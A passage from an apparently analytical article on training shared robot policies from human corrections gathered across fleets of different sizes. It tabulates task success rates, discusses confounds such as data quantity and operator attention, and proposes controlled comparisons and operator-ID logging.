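The 96-robot project also tested policies trained on corrections from fleets of different sizes, with 120 trials each on two robots that had supplied no training data. Collection time per robot was the same for every fleet size within a task. The last column shows policies trained on the combined data from the smaller and larger fleets.

| Task | Before corrections | 1 robot | 4 robots | 8 robots | 16 robots | Combined |
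|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charging | 15.8% | 0.8% | 59.2% | 59.2% | – | 60.0% |
| Stool assembly | 63.3% | 1.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 63.3% | 81.7% |
| Phone packaging | 1.7% | 1.7% | 32.5% | 65.0% | 67.5% | 79.2% |

On two of these tasks, corrections from a single robot left the policy almost useless. The researchers suggest that the policy may have overfitted to that robot's surroundings and its operator's behaviour. The policy recovered when corrections came from four robots, but they also supplied about four times as much data, from four different workplaces, so the recovery cannot be attributed to the mixture of operators. On the other two tasks, corrections from one robot helped, raising success from 35.8% to 85.8% with flowers and from 65.0% to 76.7% with clothes.

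Stool assembly got worse when the fleet grew from 8 robots to 16. One explanation the researchers offer is that people had limited capacity to monitor and intervene. Operators who have to watch more robots may react later and behave like permissive operators, whatever their own thresholds for intervening. Adding the other fleets' data brought success back to 81.7%, which shows that a pool can tolerate a weaker batch but doesn't show whether that batch helped.

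*SOP* has a similar ambiguity. After three hours of training on restocking, success was 80.5% with one robot, 88.7% with two and 92.5% with four. The time needed to reach 80% fell from 174 minutes with one robot to 72 with four, but the four robots used 287 minutes of robot time in total, about 65% more than the single robot. The larger fleet's faster learning is therefore not evidence that merging improved the data. The extra robot time also does not show that variety among workplaces or people made the data less useful, because with four robots the central program had less time to train on the data.

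These projects show that a shared policy can improve by training on corrections gathered across a fleet, probably from several people in some cases. They cannot show how much merging the same corrections differently would have helped or hurt the policy. To separate the effects of operators and robots, a laboratory could compare four arrangements with the same total hours: one operator on one robot, one operator rotating among four robots, four operators taking turns on one robot, and four operators on four robots.

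Existing fleets could prepare for other comparisons with little extra work. The 96-robot system already tags each episode with an identifier and the software process that recorded it, so adding an anonymous operator ID would only require one more field. Engineers could then retrain on the same log with different operator weights, filters or labels, and test the resulting policies on the same robots.
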